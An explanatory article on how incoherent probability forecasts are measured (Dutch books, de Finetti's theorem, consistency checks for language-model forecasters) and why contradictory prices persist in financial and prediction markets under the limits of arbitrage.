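# Why incoherent probability forecasts persist, and what that means for consistency-based AI evaluation

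## What makes a set of probability forecasts incoherent?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as a 0.6 (60%) chance that it rains tomorrow or that a party wins the next election. Weather services, betting markets and economists have long produced such forecasts, and AI language models now do too. A forecaster is anything that states probabilities for events, whether a person, a market, a language model or a system built around one.

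A set of probability forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them, and incoherent otherwise. The probabilities of overlapping events constrain one another. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so the first outcome cannot be more likely than the second. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasting systems usually receive each question on its own and commonly break even this rule.

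When market prices are incoherent, a trader can profit by buying the claim that is priced too low and selling the one that is priced too high. Economists call this arbitrage. In the textbook case it carries no risk, and the trading also pushes the prices back into line. Nobody can trade against a chatbot's answer, so contradictions might last longer there. Whether they should, and whether a lasting contradiction indicates a poor forecaster, depends on what counts as a contradiction and how we measure its size.

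### A sure loss at 60% and 60%

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, and will buy or sell claims at matching prices. A claim that pays 1 dollar if the event happens costs 60 cents, and so does a claim that pays 1 dollar if it doesn't. A bettor sells the forecaster both claims for 1.20 dollars. Exactly one will pay out, so the forecaster gets 1 dollar back and loses 20 cents whether or not the event happens. If the forecaster had given 40% to each, the bettor would have bought both claims for 80 cents and collected 1 dollar.

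A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but together lose the forecaster money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" and cautions that the loss is certain only if someone actually places and settles the bets. The forecaster may refuse to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker, and the same odds would guarantee a gain if the forecaster took the other side of every bet. A Dutch book is therefore best read as a sign that the probabilities are incoherent, not as a prediction that anyone will lose money.

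### De Finetti's theorem

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution fits all of them. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that, for a finite set, this is true if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets at the stated probabilities that guarantees the bettor a profit, so a bettor can always find one against an incoherent set. Andrews (2026) concludes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model whose answers allow no Dutch book cannot fail any other coherence test on the same answers.

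The theorem in symbols takes a little notation, which here follows Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Let $E_1,\dots,E_n$ be the events, with stated probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The atoms $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m$ are the finest outcomes that the events can tell apart. Write $M_{ij}=1$ if event $E_i$ happens in atom $\omega_j$, and $M_{ij}=0$ if not. The bettor puts a stake $b_i$ on each event, positive to buy the claim and negative to sell it. In atom $\omega_j$ the bettor then earns

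$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum positive for every $j$. By de Finetti's theorem, no such choice exists if and only if there are weights $\pi_j\ge 0$, summing to 1, with $p_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j$ for every event $i$.

An event and its opposite give two atoms, one where the event happens and one where it does not. If the forecast for each claim is 60%, a stake of $-1$ on each earns $-(1-0.6)-(0-0.6)=0.2$ in either atom, which is the 20 cents from before.

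*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) uses a geometric picture of coherence in its proofs. Each atom gives a list of zeros and ones, which is a corner of a cube, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of those corners. For an event and its opposite, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them, where the two numbers add up to 1. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line. The picture also makes the theorem plausible. If the stated probabilities are a weighted average of the corners, the bettor's earnings average zero under the same weights, so they cannot be positive at every corner. If the point lies outside the coherent set, a flat surface separates it from the set, and the coefficients of that surface are the stakes of a Dutch book.

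### How large is a contradiction?

A Dutch book with no limits on the bettor shows whether forecasts are incoherent, but not how incoherent they are. Multiplying all the stakes by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand, so a gap of one percentage point can produce as large a loss as a gap of twenty. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Measuring the degree of incoherence requires limiting the bettor, and there are two main ways to do this.

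Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at one unit and ask for the largest profit the bettor can then guarantee:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. At 60/60, the best plan is to sell half a unit of each claim, which earns 0.10 whether or not the event happens. Andrews and Sarkar also prove that the measure always equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change in any one probability. Here the nearest coherent pair is 50/50, so each probability changes by 0.10. For any event and its opposite, the measure is half the difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities.

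The program is more useful on larger sets of events. In one of their cases, a model gave 0.4000 to a stock return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the adjacent range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together, although the parts add up to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each part and sells a third of a unit of the whole makes about 0.011 in every outcome. Adding events can raise the measure but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ones, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of events.

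Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, let the bettor trade as much as they like but make the price respond. Their bettor faces a logarithmic market maker, an automatic trader that adjusts its price with every purchase. Moving the price of a claim from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\log p'-\log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p')-\log(1-p)$ if it does not, with natural logarithms. The size of the incoherence is the largest total that the bettor can guarantee. Write $a$ for the probability of the event and $c$ for that of its opposite. The result has a closed form:

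$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-c)}+\sqrt{(1-a)c}\right).$$

If the forecasts are 60% for an event and 60% for its opposite, the bettor pulls both prices down to 0.5. If the event happens, the trade on the event loses 0.182 and the trade on its opposite gains 0.223, for a net gain of about 0.041. If it doesn't happen, the gain and loss are reversed and the total is the same. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the score is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for forecasts of 50% on an event and 60% on its opposite. They tolerate lower scores because an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next still has value.

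The two measures can disagree about which contradiction is worse. Answers of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite miss a sum of 100% by ten points, as do answers of 89% and 1%. The linear program gives 0.05 for both pairs. The logarithmic measure gives about 0.010 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second, because 1% for the opposite implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, whereas 89% implies odds of only about 8 to 1. The logarithmic score also falls faster as the gap narrows. Answers of 50% and 51% score about 0.0001, a hundredth of the score for 50% and 60%, although the gap is a tenth as wide. Neither is fundamentally the correct measure. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines incoherence generally as a distance to the coherent set and discusses several possible distances.

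Paleka and colleagues also use a "frequentist" metric. It is based on an imaginary forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often an event occurred. Even this forecaster's probabilities would break the rules of probability a little, because of sampling error. The metric measures a contradiction in units of that error, scaled so that the number of simulations doesn't affect the score. Giving 60% to both an event and its negation scores about 0.29, above the threshold of 0.129.

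### The usual consistency checks

A consistency check puts logically related questions to a forecaster, normally one at a time, and compares the answers with each other. It doesn't require knowing how the events turned out. Paleka and colleagues use ten such checks, and these six cover the main ideas. The failing answers are made-up examples.

| Check | What coherence requires | Answers that fail |
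|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 60% and 60% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 60% and 40% |
| Implication | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | P 30%, Q 25% |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" is no likelier than either, and at least P + Q − 1 | P 80%, Q 70%, both 40% |
| Conditional probability | P × (Q given P) = "P and Q" | P 50%, Q given P 40%, both 30% |
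| Expected evidence | P = (P given Q) × Q + (P given not-Q) × (1 − Q) | Q 50%, P given Q 60%, P given not-Q 20%, P 55% |

The other four are variations that use "or" or longer chains of conditions. Yuan and colleagues also test partitions, which are lists of outcomes where exactly one must occur, so the probabilities have to add up to 1. By convention, a bet on a conditional question is called off if the condition fails, and nobody gains or loses.

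A forecaster can easily pass a single check for bad reasons. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. The same forecaster also passes implication and conjunction, and fails only the conditional check, because the product of two 50% answers is 25%, not 50%. The linear program is stricter in this respect because it uses every logical relation among the events at once, though the form above handles only unconditional events.

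### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Coherence is a relation between forecasts. Accuracy and calibration are relations between forecasts and outcomes.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $Y_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-Y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score. Brier summed over all categories, including both "rain" and "no rain", so the original score ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one for a yes-or-no event.

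Brier worried that forecasters would game the scoring system instead of reporting what they thought. Scoring by the squared difference removes that incentive. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 60% and 0.2425 for announcing 65%. Scoring rules are called proper when forecasters expect the lowest penalty for reporting what they believe. Predd and colleagues also use these rules to connect accuracy to coherence, proving that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens.

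A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration is a weaker standard than accuracy. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the example of a forecaster that assigns an event 0% half the time and 100% the other half, and is always right. It always assigns the opposite event 50%, and that event happens half the time. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but each pair adds up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%. The distinction also matters in practice. The vendor of Jev, a commercial AI model that returns probabilities,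 called the model calibrated in documentation that also showed a question and its negation adding up to 119%. Kato argues that the calibration claim and the 119% total need not conflict. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, criticize calibration as the main criterion for language models because incoherent estimators can satisfy it.

However, Kato shows that if every answer is calibrated, the *average* answers must be coherent. In the example, the averages are 50% and 50%, which is coherent. So if a model's answers to a question and its negation add up to 119% on average over many cases, the model cannot be calibrated on both, and we can tell this without seeing any outcomes.

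Coherence does not establish that forecasts are accurate. Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent, though the forecast is absurd. Kato interprets a consistency check that finds no violations as "not refuted", never as "calibrated".

### Why evaluators want consistency checks anyway

Computing a forecaster's Brier score requires known outcomes, so forecasts about 2035 can't be scored in time to help anyone choosing a model today. Testing on old questions avoids the wait, but the answers may be in a language model's training data, and some kinds of event have no suitable precedents. Paleka and colleagues give the example of pandemic questions before 2020. Kato adds that in everyday use, outcomes often arrive weeks late or never.

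Consistency checks need only the forecasts, so they can be run before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve in 2028, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used those checks to compare a language model before and after training. Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. The hope behind this work is that coherence can stand in for accuracy in the meantime. Paleka and colleagues found that the two were correlated across models, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular coherent model is accurate.

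### Who is contradicting whom?

Contradictory forecasts can arise in three settings. One model may contradict itself across related questions, for example by giving 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite. One model may also give 60% and 40% to two wordings of the same question. Or two different systems may give 60% and 40% to the same event. All three examples get the same scores on the measures above, exactly 0.10 on the linear program and 0.041 on the logarithmic measure, because 60% for the opposite implies 40% for the event.

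Variation across wordings, or rewording noise, suggests that a model's probabilities depend partly on the phrasing and not only on the event. It also contaminates tests on related questions, since "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail to pass?" differ in wording as well as in logic. Only the incoherence that remains after averaging over many wordings, the model's persistent incoherence, reflects how it relates the events themselves. Andrews similarly recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a test, since it is not clear that its answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role.

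With two systems, a Dutch book guarantees a loss for the pair, but not for either system alone. Suppose a bettor sells a $1 claim on an event to the system at 60% and buys the same claim from the system at 40%. The bettor makes 20 cents whatever happens. If the event happens, the system at 60% gains 40 cents and the other loses 60 cents. If it does not, the system at 60% loses 60 cents and the other gains 40 cents. Each system may be coherent by itself, and they may differ only because one has read something that the other has not.

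## Why can contradictory prices survive when traders could profit from them?

Many contradictory prices last, even though arbitrage should correct them as soon as traders notice them. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the theory, describes shares in "twin" companies that pay almost the same dividends but trade at different prices, and new government bonds that cost more than older ones with nearly identical payments. Limits of arbitrage are the costs, risks and constraints that stop traders from closing such gaps.

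Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argue that hardly any real arbitrage matches the textbook account, in which it needs no money and carries no risk. In that account, the trader pockets the price difference at once, and the two claims cancel out from then on. Suppose instead that futures contracts on the same German government bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If the two prices meet, the arbitrageur earns 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the Frankfurt exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks. An arbitrageur who doesn't have the cash must close the trade at a loss, even though waiting for the prices to meet would still have earned a profit.

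### Losing money on a good trade

Shleifer and Vishny model this problem. Most arbitrageurs invest other people's money, and those people don't understand the trades well enough to judge them except by their returns.

The model has one asset and three periods. The asset's true value is $V$, which the arbitrageurs know and their investors do not. In period 3 the noise traders learn it too, and the price equals $V$ for certain. Until then, noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, undervalue the asset by $S_1$ in period 1 and $S_2$ in period 2. The arbitrageurs manage funds of $F_1$ and then $F_2$, and invest $D_1$ of the money in period 1. There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount that both groups spend on it:

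$$p_1=V-S_1+D_1,\qquad p_2=V-S_2+F_2.$$

The second formula applies if the noise traders are still mistaken in period 2. The arbitrageurs then invest everything they have, because the price is sure to rise to $V$. How much they have depends on how they did in the meantime:

$$F_2=a\left(D_1\frac{p_2}{p_1}+F_1-D_1\right)+(1-a)F_1.$$

The expression in the large brackets is what the original funds are now worth, and $a$ measures how strongly investors react to returns. At $a=1$ the arbitrageurs bear only their trading losses, but if $a$ is greater than 1, investors also withdraw money after a loss. When the arbitrageurs are fully invested, a 1% fall in the price shrinks their funds by $a$%.

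Take $V=1$, $S_1=0.3$, $S_2=0.4$, $F_1=0.2$ and $a=1.2$, an example from the paper. If the arbitrageurs invest everything in period 1, the price is $1-0.3+0.2=0.90$. If the noise traders then become more pessimistic, the price and the funds have to satisfy two equations at once:

$$p_2=0.6+F_2,\qquad F_2=0.2\left[1-1.2\left(1-\frac{p_2}{0.9}\right)\right].$$

The solution is $p_2\approx 0.764$ and $F_2\approx 0.164$. The arbitrageurs lose about 0.030 on the asset, and their investors withdraw a further 0.006. To pay them, the arbitrageurs must reduce their holding from 0.222 to 0.214 units. When they sell, each dollar left in the asset is certain to earn 31 cents by period 3, compared with 11 cents for a dollar invested at the first price and held until then.

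The table shows how the result depends on the investors. The row for $a=1.2$ is the paper's example. The other rows with a value of $a$ use the same formulas and assume that the arbitrageurs are fully invested in period 1.

| What happens to the funds after a loss | Price in period 1 | Price in period 2 | Funds in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds are unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | As much as needed |
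| Investors replace every loss ($a=0$) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Investors neither add nor withdraw money ($a=1$) | 0.90 | 0.771 | 0.171 |
| Investors withdraw some money ($a=1.2$) | 0.90 | 0.764 | 0.164 |
| Investors withdraw a lot ($a=2$) | 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.120 |

The noise traders' error grows by 0.10 between the two periods. If investors replace losses, the price falls by the same 0.10. At $a=1.2$ it falls by 0.136, because the arbitrageurs' losses reduce their buying. Correction therefore weakens just when the mispricing grows. A loss could mean that the noise traders have become more pessimistic, which makes the trade more attractive, or that the arbitrageur is unskilled. Investors who see only the loss can't tell which, and may reasonably take their money elsewhere.

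The prospect of withdrawals also limits arbitrage before anyone has lost money. In the example, the arbitrageurs invest everything only if the chance of a deeper error is below about 35%. If the chance is 50%, they invest 0.174 and keep the rest in cash for a better opportunity. The price in period 1 is 0.874 instead of 0.90, so the gap is wider from the start.

Shleifer and Vishny limit their claim to extreme mispricing, when most of the specialists have already committed their money and outsiders don't know the market well enough to replace them. They don't claim that investors who chase returns make markets less efficient in general. If prices recover in stages, these investors may speed up the correction, because early gains bring in new money. Arbitrageurs with their own capital could also step in when others are forced to sell, and some funds restrict withdrawals.

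Some real cases resemble the model. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Franzoni, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes the hedge fund Tiger, which refused to hold technology stocks during the boom of the late 1990s. Its returns lagged, its investors left, and it liquidated in March 2000, just as the boom ended. One fund's failure is weak evidence, but Franzoni also reports broader evidence from the financial crisis. Hedge funds cut their stock holdings by 12% in the sell-off quarters of 2007 and by 31% in those of 2008. Investor withdrawals and pressure from lenders together accounted for 78% of this selling.

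### Risk from other people's mistakes

The arbitrageurs in the example lost money because the noise traders' opinion got worse before it got better. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, called this danger noise-trader risk and showed that it can make two assets with identical payoffs trade at different prices.

Both assets in their model pay a fixed dividend $r$ in every period, forever. People can always convert the safe asset into one unit of goods and back, so its price stays at 1. The other asset exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on what the next buyers will pay. Everyone invests for one period and then has to sell. A fraction $\mu$ of investors are noise traders, who misjudge next period's price by a random amount $e_t$. If their errors average zero, the price of the second asset is

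$$p_t=1+\frac{\mu e_t}{1+r}-\frac{\gamma\mu^2\sigma_e^2}{r(1+r)^2},$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors and $\gamma$ measures how much investors dislike risk. The middle term moves the price up and down with the noise traders' mood. The last term is a discount that investors demand because they don't know what mood the next noise traders will be in.

Suppose, for illustration, that $r=0.1$, $\mu=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma_e=0.2$. The second asset then sells for 0.92 on average, and a typical swing in mood moves the price by 0.09 in either direction. The dividends are certain, so all of the risk comes from other traders. This risk sustains itself, because investors who expect the price to move hold back, which in turn allows it to move.

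This result is fragile if taken literally. Gromb and Vayanos point out that it requires investors with short horizons and a market that never ends. Someone who could hold the cheaper asset forever would collect the same dividends for less money and could ignore its later price. They also cite a proof by Loewenstein and Willard that the two prices become equal again if interest rates adjust to the market, prices cannot fall below zero, or borrowing is limited. Gromb and Vayanos still accept more broadly that unpredictable demand deters arbitrage. The theory predicts the most mispricing where traders may have to sell early, and little where they can hold claims until a set payoff date.

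Most pairs of related claims are not identical, which adds ordinary risk about the payoffs. Gromb and Vayanos give a simple formula for its effect. Suppose outside investors suddenly want to buy $u$ units of an asset, and arbitrageurs sell to them and hedge with a similar asset. The price rises above the expected payoff by

$$\gamma\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)u,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the payoff and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two assets. If the correlation is perfect, the hedge removes all the risk and the gap is zero. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is still 19% as large as it would be with no hedge at all. A strict logical relation between two claims, such as an event and its opposite, therefore leaves much less room for mispricing than a loose resemblance.

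### Trading costs and the case of Palm

A trader has no reason to close a gap unless it exceeds the cost of the trade. For example, a fee of 10 cents per claim would use up the 20-cent profit from betting against forecasts of 60% and 60%.

Selling the overpriced claim can be especially expensive. A trader who doesn't own a share has to sell it short, which means borrowing it for a fee, selling it, and later buying one to give back. Gromb and Vayanos show that if short selling costs $c$ per share, an asset in high demand can trade at $c$ above another asset with the same payoff. Traders don't face this cost when they correct a price that is too low, because they do so by buying the asset. Overpricing should therefore last longer than underpricing.

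The best-known example is from March 2000. The technology company 3Com sold 5% of its stake in Palm, which made handheld computers, to the public and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Each 3Com share therefore gave its owner a claim to 1.525 Palm shares plus a piece of 3Com's other business, which could not be worth less than zero. On the first day of trading, Palm closed at 95.06 dollars, so a 3Com share should have cost at least 145 dollars. It closed at 81.81. These prices implied a value of minus 22 billion dollars for the rest of 3Com. Gromb and Vayanos report that the contradiction lasted about two months.

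This was the same kind of error as giving an event a lower probability than another event that implies it, and simple arithmetic was enough to reveal it. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, blame obstacles to short selling. An arbitrageur would have bought 3Com and sold Palm short, but few Palm shares were available to borrow, and Franzoni puts the fee at about 30% a year. The fee alone does not seem large enough to explain the 63-dollar gap, since borrowing 145 dollars' worth of Palm at that rate until the end of the year would have cost about 36 dollars. The shortage of shares must have mattered as well, along with uncertainty about when 3Com would hand over the rest of Palm.

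Palm was an extreme case, but in similar trades too, arbitrageurs couldn't judge most of the risks from the size of the price gap alone. Franzoni summarizes a study by Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford of 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which a company was worth less than its stake in another. In about 30% of them the gap never closed, often because one of the firms went bankrupt or a third company bought it. The time to convergence averaged 236 days and ranged from 1 day to 2,796. In about 15% of the positions, the lender demanded the borrowed shares back early.

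Obstacles to short selling do not explain every case. Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, studied twin shares and tested explanations such as taxes, voting rights and currency movements. Of these, only differences in how investors are taxed could explain some of the facts, but not all. Froot and Dabora suggest that local investors' moods may also play a part, since each share might follow the market where it trades most.

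### Why a riskless trade still needs money

Even if two claims are certain to pay the same amount, a trader may need a lot of capital to hold them. Lenders and exchanges require a deposit, called margin, to protect themselves if a position loses money. Gromb and Vayanos work out how much capital traders need when they must post margin separately for each side of the trade.

Suppose two assets pay the same uncertain amount, at most $\varepsilon$ above or below its average. Outside investors want to buy $u$ units of one of them. To keep the two prices equal, arbitrageurs have to sell $u$ units of that asset and buy $u$ units of the other. Each lender wants protection against the worst outcome on its own side, which is a loss of $\varepsilon$ per unit. The arbitrageurs therefore need wealth of at least

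$$W\ge 2|u|\varepsilon.$$

If investors want 1,000 units and the payoff can be 10 dollars away from its average, arbitrageurs need 20,000 dollars in collateral, 10,000 for each side of the trade. Gains on one side exactly offset losses on the other, so the combined position cannot lose money, but the lender on each side does not count the gains on the other. A single exchange that handled both sides and recognized this offset could require far less collateral. Contradictions between markets should therefore be harder to remove than contradictions within one.

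If arbitrageurs have less than the required amount, the gap stays open. It can also grow as it does in Shleifer and Vishny's model, with lenders in place of investors. A loss reduces the arbitrageurs' wealth, the lenders ask for more margin, and the arbitrageurs have to sell, which moves the price further against them. Arbitrageurs who hold several assets may sell whichever is easiest to sell, so a shock in one market can open gaps in an unrelated one.

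### Waiting for everyone else

Arbitrageurs may delay trading against a mispricing even when they have enough money between them to correct it. In the model in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002), no single trader is large enough to correct the price, which happens only when a certain share of the arbitrageurs have traded against it. They learn of the mispricing one after another, and none knows how many others found out earlier. Holding a position costs money every day, so each would like to trade just before the correction.

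An arbitrageur in this model starts trading when

$$h\times\beta=c,$$

where $h$ is the perceived chance per unit of time that the correction is about to happen, $\beta$ is the size of the gap and $c$ is the cost of holding the position for that time. With a gap of 10% and holding costs of 1% a month, it pays to wait until the chance of a correction reaches about 10% a month. With a gap of 20%, a chance of 5% is enough. The waiting feeds on itself, because the longer others are likely to wait, the less reason there is to go first.

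The delay can last because traders don't know when the mispricing began. If they all knew that the gap had to close by some date, each would want to trade a little before the others, and so on back to the start, so no one would delay. At some point all of them have noticed the mispricing, but the last to notice may believe that they were the first. Abreu and Brunnermeier prove that the mispricing never becomes common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

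In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, contradictions last longer if news of them spreads slowly, if holding costs are high, or if it takes more traders to close the gap. Large gaps close sooner than small ones, because the model assumes that the arbitrageurs together have enough money to close the gap, and a larger gap gives them more reason to trade. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, by contrast, correction is weakest when prices are furthest from the truth, because the arbitrageurs have lost money as the gap grew and can't afford to exploit it. Which prediction applies depends on whether the people who could correct a price have already lost money on it.

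Some evidence suggests that timing matters by itself. *Out of Sync*, a study of when short sellers open their positions, found that stocks were more overpriced and took longer to correct when their short sellers acted at more scattered times, even when the stocks were cheap to sell short. Franzoni also reports that Brunnermeier and Nagel found that hedge funds held more technology stocks than the market did until the peak in March 2000. The funds seem to have profited from the overpricing for a while instead of betting against it, although the data did not include their short positions.

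### Somebody has to find the contradiction

Traders can correct only the contradictions they know about, and finding them costs money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that this cost alone prevents prices from reflecting all available information. If prices already reflected everything, nobody would pay to find out more. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no information, and someone could profit by gathering it. The market settles between these extremes, with just enough error left in prices to compensate traders for looking for it.

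In their model, traders can pay a cost $c$ to learn something about an asset's payoff, or pay nothing and infer what they can from the price. More and more traders pay until the two choices are equally good. At that point,

$$\frac{\text{variance of the payoff given only the price}}{\text{variance of the payoff given the information}}=e^{2\gamma c},$$

where $\gamma$ is again traders' dislike of risk. If $\gamma c$ is 0.05, someone who relies on the price faces about 10% more variance than someone who paid. As the cost approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1 and the price reveals nearly everything. Adding more noise traders does not change the ratio, because their mistakes make information more profitable and so more people buy it.

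Grossman and Stiglitz's argument is about information on payoffs, but it also applies to contradictions between prices. Traders should quickly notice a mismatch that a computer can find by adding two numbers, but one that takes an expert a month to find can survive as long as the profit from trading on it is less than the cost of the expert's time.

### Is money still scarce?

Much of this theory assumes that the people who understand a mispricing have too little money to correct it, which was easier to believe in 1997. Makarov and Plantin (2012), in *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage*, note that finance has since attracted large numbers of skilled people and that hedge funds have removed many of the old restrictions. They doubt that sophisticated investors, taken together, are still short of capital. If these investors do have enough capital between them, it is hard to see why an arbitrageur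 with a good idea and little money doesn't bring in one who has plenty.

Makarov and Plantin argue that contradictory prices can survive because nobody can patent a trading idea. In their model there are at least as many arbitrageurs as opportunities, so there is enough capital to exploit all of them, but each arbitrageur can hold only one at a time. Someone who has found two could sell one to a colleague, but would have to explain the trade, which would teach the colleague how to find similar ones. If the seller would lose more from the future competition than the sale would bring in, the spare opportunity goes unused. This happens for trades that take neither a very short nor a very long time to pay off, and this range of payoff times widens when opportunities are easier to find. Unique opportunities are less affected, since sharing one gives away nothing that a rival could use again.

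*Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, by Kondo and Papanikolaou, models banks that have unlimited money and can understand an arbitrageur's idea, but could also use it themselves and cut the arbitrageur out. A bank won't steal ordinary ideas, because it would lose future business, but an exceptional idea may be worth more than that business. Arbitrageurs therefore keep their best ideas to themselves, which leaves the most profitable opportunities short of money. Greater competition between banks can make the problem worse, because it lowers the value of the future business that a bank would lose by stealing.

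A lone arbitrageur may not want to close a price gap completely. In Kondo and Papanikolaou's model, an arbitrageur with unlimited money and no rivals closes only half the gap, because further trading would reduce the profit on every unit. They caution that this result comes from the model having only one round of trading.

These models explain how gaps can persist even when capital is plentiful, but only where knowledge is scarce. They can't explain Palm, because that gap would have persisted even if newspapers had printed the calculation. Shleifer and Vishny concede that their account also fits new and obscure opportunities better than famous ones, though they argue that investors are slow to act on published research, especially when the profits are irregular. Plentiful capital should therefore remove contradictions that are easy to see and cheap to trade on. A contradiction can survive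 if its discoverers keep it secret, and even an obvious one can survive if trading against it is expensive or impossible.

### When to expect a correction

Across the models, whether contradictory prices survive depends on what the claims pay, what the trade costs, who has money and who knows about the gap.

| | Fast correction | Slow correction | Little or no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The claims must pay the same on a known, near date | The date is distant or uncertain | There is no final date, or the link between the claims may break |
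| Costs | Small compared with the gap | They build up while traders wait | Larger than the gap, or nobody can borrow the overpriced claim |
| Money | Traders use their own money and can wait | Investors or lenders may pull out after losses | The traders who understand the gap have run out of money |
| Knowledge | Anyone can see the gap and one trader can close it | Traders find out at different times and need one another | Finding the gap costs more than it is worth |

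A gap closes quickly only when conditions are favorable in all four rows. One serious obstacle can keep it open, as the shortage of Palm shares did even though the arithmetic was obvious. According to the models, if costs are the only obstacle, traders should shrink a gap to roughly the cost of the cheapest trade against it and then stop. A lasting gap much larger than that suggests another obstacle, such as a limit on how much anyone can trade or a real chance that the two claims will pay different amounts.

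Some price gaps close without help from traders. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, the price returns to 1 in period 3 because everyone learns what the asset is worth, not because arbitrageurs push it there. Similarly, a claim on an event pays either 1 dollar or nothing once the outcome is known, so any contradiction in its price then disappears, whether or not anyone traded against it.

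## How long do contradictory probabilities last in prediction markets?

In prediction markets, contradictory prices can last from a few seconds to several weeks, depending largely on whether a trader can collect the profit immediately or has to wait for the outcome. People often read the prices as probabilities, so 60 cents for a 1-dollar claim means 60%. Most of the recent evidence comes from Polymarket, a large prediction market that records every completed trade on a public blockchain.

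### Gaps that close in seconds

Each question on Polymarket has a YES claim and a NO claim, and exactly one of them pays out. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) explains how the platform keeps the two prices consistent. Anyone can pay $1 to create a YES and a NO, or hand in one of each and get $1 back. If the pair sells for $1.03, a trader can create pairs and sell them. If it costs $0.97, a trader can buy pairs and hand them in. Either way, the trader profits immediately and doesn't need to know anything about the event.

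Contradictions between the two sides of a single market are very rare. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the offers in 3,042 markets on 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They found seven cases that a trader could have exploited, all during play, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. They left out 30 more that appeared after games had ended, when most traders had withdrawn and only old offers remained. They could check each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so the true durations may be shorter, and they would have missed any contradiction that appeared and disappeared between checks.

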